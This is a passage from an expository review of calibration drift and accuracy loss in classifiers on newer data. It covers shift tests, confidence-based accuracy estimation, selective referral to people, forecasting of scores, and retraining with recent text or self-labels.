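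### Calibration on altered or unfamiliar data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early comparison of calibration methods on shifted data. In the image tests, the researchers applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on the original and slightly distorted images, but the ECE rose considerably as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling was still usually better than no correction.

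The text experiment used a small network trained on ten of the 20 newsgroups in a collection of online posts. The network labelled 95.5 percent of new posts from those ten groups correctly. It was then tested on posts from the other ten groups, where every prediction was wrong because it could only choose among the groups it was trained on. These posts resemble papers on a new topic that has no heading yet.

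Most of the methods were more uncertain about unfamiliar groups than familiar ones, and more uncertain still about sentences from an unrelated collection. Confidence can therefore fall on documents that a model cannot label correctly. However, temperature scaling did not noticeably increase uncertainty on the unfamiliar groups. The most reliable method was an *ensemble*, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but suggest that five may be enough. Averaging helps when the networks disagree about an unfamiliar document. If one network gives a high probability to physics and another gives a high probability to computer vision, the average for each label is near 50 percent. Averaging does not help when a reused term misleads all the networks in the same way.

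A third experiment comes closer to changing terminology. The task was to predict whether someone would click on an online advertisement, using records that contain many category codes. The researchers replaced some of these codes with random new ones to imitate how codes appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling then gave worse probabilities than no correction. Random replacement is only a rough imitation of language change, because people don't rename things at random.

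None of these experiments compares older documents with newer ones. The newsgroup test involves *domain shift*, a change in the source or subject of the documents, and the other two use artificial changes. Ovadia and colleagues also tested networks that were small by later standards, and their text model was not pretrained on a large collection. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work by Wiles and colleagues, who found that larger models and larger pretraining collections tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data. The 2019 results are good evidence that a correction can fail under shift, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how badly a current model would do on next year's papers.

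### Clinical models tested on later patients

The longest records of calibration over time come from medicine, where hospitals use models to predict a patient's risk of a complication. Most of these models use patient data such as age and medication rather than research papers. But researchers have tested them on later years, and predicting a yes-or-no outcome resembles deciding whether one heading applies to a paper.

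Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested each on nine later years. All seven could still rank patients by risk. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, there remained a roughly 0.75 probability that a patient who developed the injury had a higher predicted risk than one who didn't. But the models increasingly overestimated risk.

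The main reason seems to be that the injury became less common, falling from 7.7 to 6.2 percent of admissions. Davis and colleagues found a strong link between this change and the overprediction. A model whose average prediction had stayed at 7.7 percent would have overstated the risk by about a quarter at the end. The same could happen with subject headings. An old classifier's probabilities will tend to be too high for topics that have become less common and too low for those that have become more common.

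Another model, EuroSCORE, predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its average prediction rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. By the end of the period, it overstated the risk by a factor of 2.7.

Some types of model may drift less than others, but the evidence conflicts on which ones, so choosing a particular type is not a dependable way to prevent drift. In the kidney study, overprediction grew over time for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found a similar difference when predicting death within 30 days of admission. However, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression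 stayed well calibrated on later patients and tree-based models did not.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all four, often before their ability to rank patients had detectably declined. If subject classifiers behave the same way, a service that checks only the ranking will notice the problem late. Four systems from one organisation are too few to show how often calibration drifts first.

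Drift does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that calibration changed in models of sepsis and delirium, while their ranking of patients by risk stayed stable. The changes did not affect the models' clinical usefulness, judged by weighing the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones. For example, if staff act only on probabilities above 50 percent, a drift from 30 to 35 percent does not change their decisions.

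Calibration also does not always worsen steadily. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that advertising models underestimated clicks on some days after training and overestimated them on others, with no steady trend, contrary to the expectation that they would become less calibrated each day. The test covered only a few days, so it is weak evidence about what happens over years.

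Recalibrating a model with labels from the later period can remove much of its calibration error. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), doing this for credit models reduced their ECE on later loans from between 0.071 and 0.081 to between 0.005 and 0.029. The researchers treat this as a diagnosis rather than a usable correction, because a lender does not have those labels when it makes its decisions. The models were also mediocre at ranking borrowers, with an AUROC of at most 0.66 for telling loans that went bad from the rest. Correcting the level of their probabilities would not improve that ranking.

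### What happens on later text

There is less evidence from dated text. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) tested two question-answering models on questions whose answers could have changed since training. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence score improved calibration, which means the models had been overconfident on average. Subtracting more for facts that were likely to have expired, such as the name of a minister rather than the location of a river, improved calibration more.

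The study also let a model search a newer collection of documents. This produced more correct answers than the old collection, but worse calibration than adjusting the confidence without updating the documents. Newer documents may therefore do more to improve the answers than to help choose which ones to check. But the correct subject heading for a paper usually doesn't expire, unlike facts about who holds an office.

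The AI-writing detector described in the previous section became less accurate on later human writing, and *Hitting a Moving Target* reports that it also became worse at ranking human texts above AI texts. It would therefore be risky to assume that a text classifier will keep its ranking ability, as the kidney models did for nine years.

The experiments in which Liu and colleagues rewrote older abstracts with synonyms contain some indirect evidence. Before any adaptation, their classifiers gave these results:

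| Documents | Precision, training period | Precision, later period | Recall, training period | Recall, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws | 86.1 | 79.7 | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| Computer science abstracts | 66.7 | 52.1 | 58.5 | 40.2 |

A document gets no label if every probability is below 50 percent. On the later laws, the classifier missed many more labels, but those it assigned were still mostly right. We would expect this if many probabilities had dropped below 50 percent, so confidence probably fell on some of the later laws. These laws may also have had more correct labels each, which would lower recall too.

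The abstracts, by contrast, suggest some overconfidence. Only about half of the labels assigned to later abstracts were right, though each had a probability of at least 50 percent. The probabilities could match this precision only if nearly all of them were barely above 50 percent, which seems less likely than some overconfidence. But if the precision is an average over papers and counts those without any label as zero, it could be this low without overconfidence.

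There is little evidence on how the confidence of literature classifiers changes with publication date. Experiments that split papers by date mainly report accuracy or F1, and there may not yet be a study that measures calibration for each publication year. A researcher could run one without much difficulty by training a classifier on papers up to 2015 and testing it on the same number of papers from each later year. Accuracy, mean confidence and ECE for each year would show whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does, and AUROC would show whether confidence still separates right labels from wrong ones.

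### Sending uncertain papers to a person

Guo and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when a network's confidence is low. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) describes a system that accepts a prediction if its confidence reaches a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of predictions it accepts, and *risk* is the error rate among them. A lower threshold increases coverage and usually risk as well.

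Suppose a service accepts labels with at least 80 percent confidence and refers the other papers to a person. A batch of 1,000 newer papers arrives, and the classifier mislabels 300 of them. These invented results show how much depends on the way confidence behaves:

| Confidence on the newer papers | Papers referred | Errors among them | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as far as accuracy | 500 | 250 | 90% |
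| Too high, but still ranks errors well | 200 | 150 | 81% |
| Too high and unrelated to errors | 200 | 60 | 70% |

If confidence falls as far as accuracy, the rule works as intended. The accepted labels remain reliable, but the people who review papers have more work. A sudden increase in referrals would also alert the people running the service that something had changed.

If confidence is too high but still ranks errors well, the referred papers contain half of the errors, and the rest go into the index. The service can fix this by raising the threshold, since referring the 500 least certain papers would catch the same 250 errors as in the first row. But it would need some labelled newer papers to know how far to raise the threshold, and the number of referrals would not show that there was a problem.

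If confidence is unrelated to errors, no confidence threshold will make the accepted labels more accurate. Whether the service refers 200 papers or 500 for review, 30 percent of the accepted labels are wrong. Reviewing papers chosen at random would work just as well, so the service has to improve the classifier. Some methods adapt a model to new text by making its predictions more certain, which could leave the service worse off if those predictions are wrong.

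The service could instead refer a fixed share of papers, such as the least certain 20 percent. This keeps the workload constant even if all confidences drift upwards, but the accuracy of the accepted labels can still fall. With a fixed threshold, the workload can change unexpectedly. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for several kinds of distribution shift, notes that referring predictions can raise accuracy on shifted data, but that it is difficult to keep the referral rate at the desired level.

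Even a small loss of accuracy can leave accepted labels less accurate than promised. Brom tested Jev, a model that chooses among options written in ordinary language, on identifying what people wanted from voice-assistant requests. Brom set the confidence threshold on English requests so that at least 95 percent of accepted answers would be right, then applied it to 51 other language versions. Accepted answers met the 95 percent target in only 8 of them, although Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) never exceeded 0.03.

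The English threshold left little room for error. Jev accepted more than 99 percent of the English requests, and 96.2 percent of those answers were right, only 1.2 points above the 95 percent target. Every language that lost at least that much accuracy missed the target. These results show a change of language rather than of time, but the same arithmetic applies to newer papers. A service with a 95 percent target and 96 percent accuracy can lose only one point before it falls below the target, and the average loss per year on the AI conference task of Luu and colleagues is larger than that.

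Brom reports that confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROC values between 0.80 and 0.96, but thresholds set on those scores still failed, even when the new requests were of the same kind as the calibration sample. A threshold that just met its target on the sample missed it too often in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method with a statistical safety margin did so in none. The margin makes the system accept fewer answers, and it does not protect against shift. In a further experiment with data that changed over time, rechecking the threshold in every period kept it on target more often where the model's accuracy was falling.

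For such a check, the service needs labels for some of the papers it would normally accept. Reviewers who see only low-confidence papers never see a vision paper that the classifier labels as physics with 99.8 percent confidence, so their corrections can't show how common such mistakes are. If they instead check a random sample of 100 accepted papers and find 81 labels right, the true accuracy for accepted papers is probably between about 72 and 88 percent, which is enough to show that a promise of 90 percent no longer holds.

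## Detecting or predicting the loss before new labels arrive

Checking a random sample of papers by hand takes time, and a service may go months without new labels. Until they arrive, its operators have only the new documents, the model's predictions on them and the older labelled data. They can use these to investigate three questions, each of which has to be answered separately: whether the documents have changed, whether the model has become less accurate, and which documents it is most likely to have mislabelled.

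Documents can change without affecting accuracy, for example when a word such as "delve" becomes fashionable. Accuracy can also fall when a new MeSH heading such as "Tauopathies" changes the correct labels, even if the documents stay the same. Knowing that a model mislabels a fifth of new papers also doesn't identify which papers are mislabeled.

### Comparing old and new documents

A *two-sample test* estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two samples. Such tests work best on a few numbers per document, so researchers reduce each document to a short list of numbers, such as the probability the classifier assigns to each label. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one of these numbers, compares the share of old documents below each possible cut-off with the share of new ones, and measures the difference between the samples by the largest gap.

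Suppose that 10 percent of old papers and 14 percent of new ones have a confidence below 0.6, and that no other cut-off gives a wider gap. The test statistic is then 0.04. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, it has to reach about 0.061 with 1,000 papers in each sample, but only about 0.019 with 10,000. The same change is therefore significant only in the larger samples, so significance is a poor measure of how much a change matters.

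Running a separate test for every label also produces more false alarms. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With ten labels, at least one test must give a p-value below 0.005 to signal a shift. With OpenAlex's roughly 4,500 topics, the threshold is about 0.00001, so a change confined to one small topic would be hard to detect.

A developer can also train a second classifier to tell old documents from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the rest for testing. If the samples are the same size and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. If it gets 540 of 1,000 test documents right, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a result that far from 500 only about 1 percent of the time.

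In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the new images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class. The table shows how often each method detected a change, averaged over all the alterations.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
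| Tests on the label classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Tests on the raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the probabilities of the existing classifier, which a service already has, worked best. Small changes were harder to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only one image in ten, these tests detected the change 25 percent of the time with 100 new images and 54 percent with 1,000, compared with 64 and 84 percent when they altered every image. The lower figures are probably more relevant here, because new terms may appear in only a small share of papers. However, the researchers tested only images and left text to later work, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many papers a service would need.

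Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. In one dataset, the old images showed 100 objects from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the new ones showed the same objects from the other side. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

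Similarly, a classifier could do well at separating 2015 papers from 2025 papers just by looking for "ChatGPT" or "delve". Its success wouldn't show whether a topic classifier was making more mistakes.

To find out whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the documents that the second classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the original model's predictions against those labels. In their experiments, this meant labelling only between a thousandth and a hundredth of the images in the sample. The method still needs some labels, and the documents it selects are not a random sample, so the model's accuracy on them may differ a lot from its accuracy on all new documents.

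Even a large, lasting change in the documents does not determine whether accuracy goes up or down. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated documents. Both versions did worse on more recent papers when matching citations to the right papers, but better on more recent articles when answering questions about the news.

### Picking out the documents most at risk

People who can check only some of a service's papers would ideally start with those the model has probably mislabelled. Liu and colleagues, whose method rewrites older abstracts with synonyms, use three scores to choose which later documents to adapt their classifier to. They tested the scores on hospital notes, EU laws and computer science abstracts. In all three tasks, a document can have several labels, and the model computes a separate probability for each label.

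One score combines low confidence with high *entropy*, a measure of how undecided the model is. If p is the probability of a label and L is the number of labels, the average entropy is

H = (1/L) Σ −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

The method flags a paper if its highest probability is below 0.5 and H is above 0.25. With 30 labels, a paper with a probability of 0.4 for one label and 0.01 for each of the rest has an H of 0.08, so the method does not flag it. If each of the other probabilities is 0.08 instead, H is 0.29 and the method flags the paper. The method never flags a confident mistake, because it only flags papers whose highest probability is below 0.5, and the model assigns no label to those papers.

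The next score measures how unusual a document's embedding is. The *Mahalanobis distance* is the distance from the average embedding of the old documents, adjusted for how much those documents vary in each direction:

d = √((E − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (E − μ))

Here E is the embedding of the new document, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the old embeddings. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among old documents. A new document that differs from the average by 1 in the first number has a distance of 1, but one that differs by 1 in the second has a distance of 10, because the second number hardly varied among old documents. Liu and colleagues rescale the distances so that the old documents range from 0 to 1, and they flag the 10 percent of new documents with the largest distances.

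A single average describes a whole literature only crudely, so a paper on a small but long-established subject can be farther from it than a paper on an entirely new subject.

The last score is based directly on terminology. Liu and colleagues look up each document's terms in a list of the field's concepts, such as MeSH for medicine. The *surprisal* of a concept c is −log(p(c) + ε), where p(c) is the share of old documents that contain c, and ε is a small constant that keeps the surprisal finite for concepts that never occurred in those documents. Rarer concepts have higher surprisal. A document's score is the average surprisal of its concepts, and the method again flags the top 10 percent.

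A paper might contain three concepts that occur in 10 percent, 1 percent and none of the old documents. With natural logarithms and a floor of 0.000001, their surprisals are 2.3, 4.6 and 13.8, which average 6.9. Two thirds of the sum comes from the unseen concept, whose surprisal depends entirely on the floor. The next table compares this paper with another whose three concepts each occur in 0.3 percent of old documents.

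| Floor | Paper with one unseen concept | Paper with three rare concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.000000001 | 9.2 | 5.8 |

The paper with three rare concepts ranks first under the highest floor, but the paper with the unseen concept ranks first under the other two floors. The choice of floor can therefore change which papers are in the top 10 percent. Liu and colleagues do not report which floor they used, so nobody can reproduce their ranking exactly from the formula.

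The floor does not affect two other weaknesses. Names missing from the list of concepts add nothing to the score, and the newest names are the most likely to be missing. A reused term such as "diffusion" has low surprisal because it was common in the old papers, but its old associations can make a classifier confidently wrong.

The three scores mostly flag different documents. Liu and colleagues report how much the flagged sets overlap, so readers can calculate how often documents flagged by the other two scores also met the conditions for low confidence and high entropy.

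| Collection | All later documents | Top 10% by surprisal | Top 10% by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 27.7% | 30.5% | 60.9% |
| EU laws | 27.5% | 44.8% | 80.3% |
| Computer science abstracts | 25.8% | 27.1% | 43.8% |

Among the computer science abstracts, those with the rarest concepts were barely more likely than the others to have uncertain predictions. The classifier may have handled the rare terms well, or it may often have been confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the terminology score captures something the other two miss, but a random score would also overlap little with the others. They judged the scores by how much the flagged documents helped to improve the model, and did not report whether the model made more errors on those documents than on the rest. They could easily check this because their later documents have labels.

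None of the three scores shows by itself that accuracy has fallen. Flagging the top 10 percent of documents always flags 10 percent, even if nothing has changed. The average scores for each year are more informative about change. For computer science abstracts, average surprisal rose from 1.36 in 2021 to 1.43 in 2025, and the other two averages also rose slightly. But surprisal does not always rise as documents get newer. For EU laws, it went from 1.54 in 2011 to 1.60 in 2013, then fell to 1.53 in 2015.

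### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The most obvious way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence on the new documents, but this works only if the model is still well calibrated. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence, or ATC, that needs a weaker assumption. It works as follows:

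1. Run the model on labelled old documents that it did not train on, and count its errors. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 papers wrong.
2. Find the threshold that puts the same number of papers below it. If the 100 least certain papers all have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62.
3. Run the model on the new papers and count how many fall below that threshold. If 14 percent do, the estimated error rate is 14 percent and the estimated accuracy is 86 percent.

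ATC assumes only that the share of papers below the threshold keeps matching the model's error rate, not that those papers are the ones the model got wrong. It can therefore work with a model that was overconfident from the start, because the threshold adjusts for the overconfidence.

However, the estimate can be far too high if the model assigns high confidence to its new errors. Suppose its real accuracy on the new papers is 70 percent. Then 30 percent of its labels are wrong, but only 14 percent of papers fall below the confidence threshold, so at least 16 percent of papers are labeled wrongly with confidence above the threshold.

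Garg and colleagues compared ATC with averaging the confidence and other methods on many datasets. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data. The last two rows come from tests in which the categories stayed the same but the new photographs showed kinds of animal or object missing from the training data.

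| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs, other collections | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was more accurate in every row, but its errors are large compared with the losses a service would want to detect. On the AI conference task of Luu and colleagues, a model lost about 1.8 points a year. ATC's average error was almost that large on the Amazon reviews and about four times as large on the online comments. The Amazon test uses reviews by people who are not in the training data, and the comments test uses comments that mention particular groups of people, so neither tests a change over time. ATC did worst on the photographs of new kinds, which are probably the closest match to new subjects that belong under an existing heading.

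Garg and colleagues also tested a method that trains two models on the same data and estimates the error rate as the share of documents on which they disagree. This misses errors where both models assign the same wrong label. The estimates were off by 17.9 points on the Amazon reviews and 16.7 on the comments.

### Why unlabelled documents are not enough

No method, including ATC, can estimate accuracy on new unlabelled data in every case. Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data together determine P(y|x), the probability that each label is correct for a given new document. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

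Suppose researchers will publish exactly the same papers next year whether NLM leaves MeSH unchanged or adds a heading that changes the correct label of one paper in ten. Any method that uses only the old labelled data and the new papers will give the same estimate of the model's accuracy in both cases. But the actual accuracy will differ, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one of them.

A method therefore has to assume something about the kind of shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) assumes label shift, as when an outbreak makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Its method uses the classifier's predictions to estimate the new proportions of the labels.

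Suppose a classifier decides whether papers are about physics. On old labelled papers, it labelled 80 percent of the physics papers as physics, and wrongly did the same to 5 percent of the others. If s is the share of physics papers, the share that it labels as physics is

0.80 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

Physics papers made up 10 percent of the old papers (s = 0.10), so the classifier labelled 12.5 percent as physics and labelled 93.5 percent of them correctly overall. It labels 27.5 percent of the new papers as physics. Solving for s gives (0.275 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 30 percent. Under label shift, the two error rates stay the same, so the classifier's accuracy is now 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70, or 90.5 percent. With more than two labels, the calculation is the same but uses a table of how often the classifier gives each label to documents of each kind (a *confusion matrix*).

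The method works only if the shift is label shift, every label in the new documents also occurs in the training data, and the confusion matrix is invertible. In the example, the last condition means that the classifier must predict physics at a different rate for physics papers than for other papers. If both rates were 5 percent, its predictions would contain no information about s. The classifier does not have to be accurate or well calibrated. But rare labels make the estimate less reliable, so the method would need a lot of data for a scheme with thousands of topics.

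If other kinds of shift are possible, the same 27.5 percent fits very different accuracies:

| What changed | True share of physics | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More physics papers, written as before | 30% | 90.5% |
| More papers of the kind the classifier labels as physics, with each label as likely to be right as before | 19% | 88.4% |
| No more physics papers, but other fields now use words such as "diffusion" | 10% | 78.5% |

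The first row is label shift and the second is a simple form of covariate shift. In the third, the classifier mistakes more papers from other fields for physics, and a service that assumed label shift would overestimate the classifier's accuracy by 12 points. Changing terminology tends to violate the label shift assumption because it changes how people write about the same topic. The method therefore works best when a field has grown or shrunk but its language has stayed much the same.

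Lipton and colleagues also show that, under their conditions, the proportions of the predicted labels change if and only if the proportions of the correct labels do. A service can therefore test for label shift by comparing only the predicted labels on older and newer documents. If the conditions might not hold, a difference in the predicted labels still means that the documents have changed, since the model has not, but the service can't tell from it how they changed.

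### Forecasting accuracy from earlier scores

A service with labelled documents from every year can instead forecast its next accuracy value from past ones. Thomas and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets of dated documents with 13 open models, six of which they also ran in a mode that reasons before answering, making 19 versions in total. The tasks included assigning MeSH headings to PubMed articles, subject categories to arXiv titles and classes to patents. For each model and dataset, they calculated a score for every year or month and predicted each score from the earlier ones.

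The simplest forecast averages all the earlier scores, which is in effect what people do when they rely on a single benchmark result that covers many years. Another uses only the latest score. *Exponential smoothing* uses an average in which older scores count for less and less, and Chronos-2 is a neural network pretrained to forecast time series. These are their average errors, in percentage points:

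| Forecast | Yearly scores | Monthly scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest yearly score reduced the average error by about a third, and the more complicated methods added little. Those methods helped more with monthly scores. A monthly score usually comes from fewer documents and varies more by chance, which may be why combining several months works better than relying on the last one.

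The forecasts also affect which model a service would choose. On the arXiv task, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had the highest average of all earlier scores in all 11 years tested, but a reasoning version of Qwen3 was the best model in 10 of them. Qwen3 had overtaken Llama on more recent papers, but the average obscured this because it included many older scores. Across the datasets, forecasts that took time into account roughly halved how often the chosen model scored more than two points below the best one.

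A more accurate forecast of model scores does not always lead to a better choice of model. With monthly scores, using the latest score gave smaller errors than averaging but picked the best model less often. Thomas and colleagues explain that much of the improvement in accuracy was the same for every model. If next month's papers are harder and every model drops by three points, a forecast that accounts for the drop is more accurate but ranks the models in the same order.

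Most of the documents behind these scores existed before the models' training ended, since the datasets start between 1999 and 2019 and the models are much newer. Most of the scores therefore don't measure how much accuracy a deployed model loses after training. The results show that a model's scores on neighbouring years are similar, but they only partly test how it performs on documents newer than the model. Thomas and colleagues addressed this in a further test on programming problems, using only problems published after each model's training period, both for the forecasts and for the scores to be predicted. Relying on the latest month still reduced the average error by 39 percent. That supports the method, but a monthly series of programming problems is quite different from a yearly series of research papers.

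Forecasting also requires labels from several earlier periods. Thomas and colleagues forecast a score only if they had earlier scores for at least five consecutive years or 12 consecutive months. The labels also have to be recent, since errors grew steadily with the age of the score. A service that gets its labels two years late would have to rely on a two-year-old score. A forecast gives only the overall accuracy, so it can't help pick out individual papers for review.

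A forecast based on past scores will also miss a sudden change. Suppose a classifier's accuracy has been 84 percent for years and a pandemic or a revision of MeSH lowers it to 74 percent. Every method in the table would forecast about 84 percent, 10 points too high. After labels from the first bad year arrive, using the latest score as the forecast gives 74 percent, but averaging it with six earlier years at 84 percent still gives 82.6 percent.

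A shift test needs no labels, so a service could run one as soon as the new papers arrive and label a random sample early if the result is significant. If accuracy has fallen to 74 percent, a sample of 200 papers will usually give an estimate within about 6 points of that, close enough to show that the forecast of 84 percent is wrong. But if a new heading has changed the correct labels of papers that look the same as before, the shift test will not detect the change, so the service also needs to label some papers at regular intervals.

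## Repairing a model with new text or with new labels

A service whose classifier has become less accurate can retrain it on recent papers, with or without labels. New papers arrive every day anyway, but someone who knows the field has to read each one to label it, so it matters whether unlabelled papers are enough to restore accuracy.

Luu and colleagues conclude that training on unlabelled text from the right period is no substitute for labelled examples from that period. In their view, unlabelled text lacks the most important information, which is how people now label papers. Another view is that an old classifier mainly lacks knowledge of recent language. If so, continued pretraining on recent abstracts could teach it that "ControlNet" occurs in the same contexts as "image generation", and the old labels would then be enough for it to place the term under computer vision.

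### Old labels with recent text

Luu and colleagues tested this on classifying scientific terms by type. Before fine-tuning GPT-2, they continued its pretraining on scientific papers from either the oldest or the newest period. The table gives the F1 scores on abstracts from 2010–2016.

| Continued pretraining | Labels from 1980–1999 | Labels from 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 72.5 |
| Papers from 1980–1999 | 66.4 | 75.0 |
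| Papers from 2010–2016 | 66.8 | 76.0 |

Training on the text of recent papers raised the score of the model with old labels by 9.6 points, but training on papers from 1980–1999 raised it by 9.2 points. Almost all of the gain therefore came from training on more scientific writing, whatever its date, so it isn't strong support for using new text alone. GPT-2 had learned from general web pages, so it could learn a lot about how scientists write even from papers several decades old.

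A model trained on recent labels without extra text scored 72.5, which was 5.7 points higher than one trained on old labels with recent text. But continued pretraining on recent papers made the age of the labels matter less. Switching from old to recent labels gained 15.3 points without this pretraining and 9.2 points with it.

New text helped even less with predicting the political party of a tweet's author. Continued pretraining on 2020 tweets raised the 2015 model's F1 on tweets from that year only from 48.4 to 50.8, while training on recent labels alone gave an F1 of 78.0. For news summaries, continued pretraining changed the score by only 0.1 points, whichever period the text came from.

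Restaurant reviews were the exception, because text helped more than newer labels did. Recent reviews raised the older model's score on 2019 reviews from 58.3 to 62.3, and old reviews raised it to 60.1, while newer labels made almost no difference.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern. Röttger and Pierrehumbert reported that a classifier of Reddit comments improved more with text from the right field than with text from the right period. Su and colleagues found that, on arXiv abstracts, recent text worked better than text as old as the labels only when they chose to hide words whose meaning had changed. The gain was then 0.7 points.

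### Updating a model as text arrives

A language model can also learn from each new document right after predicting it, a method called *dynamic evaluation*. The model takes a small training step on the document before moving on to the next. This needs no labels, because the document itself contains the words the model should have predicted.

Lazaridou and colleagues found that dynamic evaluation reduced an out-of-date model's perplexity on emerging words from 110 to 66. The average probability of the correct word therefore rose from 0.9 to 1.5 percent. But these words make up only about 0.66 percent of the text, so the improvement lowers the average loss per word by

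0.0066 × ln(110/66) = 0.0034

That is about 5 percent of the gap between the out-of-date and up-to-date models. Dynamic evaluation can improve predictions of other words too, but better word predictions don't necessarily lead to better labels.

*Time vectors* are a way to update a classifier without training it again. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith introduced them in 2024 in *Time Is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. A time vector is the difference between a model's parameters after training on text from one period and its parameters before. A developer who has old labels but no recent ones can train one copy of the model on old text and another on recent text, and then compute

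new classifier = old classifier + (recent-text model − old-text model)

The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two text models share, such as a scientific style, and keep what changed between the periods. Thomas and colleagues cite the method as one whose updates carry over to future text. It should help more when the date of the text matters more. In the science task above, replacing old papers with recent ones improved the model with old labels by only 0.4 points, so a time vector would probably help little there.

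### Letting the old model label new papers

*Self-labelling* is a way to train on recent papers without paying for new labels. The old classifier labels the recent papers, and the developer trains a new classifier on them together with the original labelled papers.

Training a model on labels predicted by an older classifier can teach it new terms. Suppose the older classifier's training data didn't include "ControlNet", but it correctly labels most papers that mention the term as computer vision because they also contain words such as "image". A classifier trained on those papers and labels will learn to associate "ControlNet" with computer vision. It can then label a paper correctly even if the other clues are weak.

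The same process can also pass the old classifier's mistakes on to the new one. If the old classifier labels most papers about diffusion models as physics, the new one will learn from hundreds of examples to do the same.

Agarwal and Nenkova compared self-labelling with continued pretraining and with new human labels. The table gives the average gain in F1 over models trained only on the oldest human labels.

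| Model | Method | Names in tweets | Sentiment of reviews | Section of a news article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | New human labels | 1.1 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| BERT | Continued pretraining | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| BERT | Self-labelling | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| RoBERTa | New human labels | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| RoBERTa | Continued pretraining | −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| RoBERTa | Self-labelling | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

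Self-labelling improved the scores in all six cases, while continued pretraining improved them in only three. A simpler form of continued pretraining had lowered scores drastically, probably because there was too little new text. For the version in the table, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the old labels, trained it on the newer text, and then fine-tuned it on the old labels again.

Self-labelling did better than new human labels at recognizing names in tweets, but the comparison is uneven because the models with new human labels trained on one period, while the self-labelled models trained on the old human labels plus tweets from a second period. When Agarwal and Nenkova combined the old and new human labels, self-labelling no longer did better. On predicting news sections, the task closest to subject indexing, self-labelling achieved only about a sixth of the gain from new human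 labels with RoBERTa, and less with BERT.

Self-labelling also gave no benefit in a harder test by Liu and colleagues, who applied it to hospital notes, EU laws and computer science abstracts, with gaps of 7 to 26 years between the training and test periods. Micro F1 stayed at about 46 on the abstracts and fell from 64.5 to 62.4 on the laws. Before adaptation, the classifier found only about 40 percent of the correct labels on later abstracts, so a new model trained on its predictions would have learned to leave out most of them.

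### Making a model more certain

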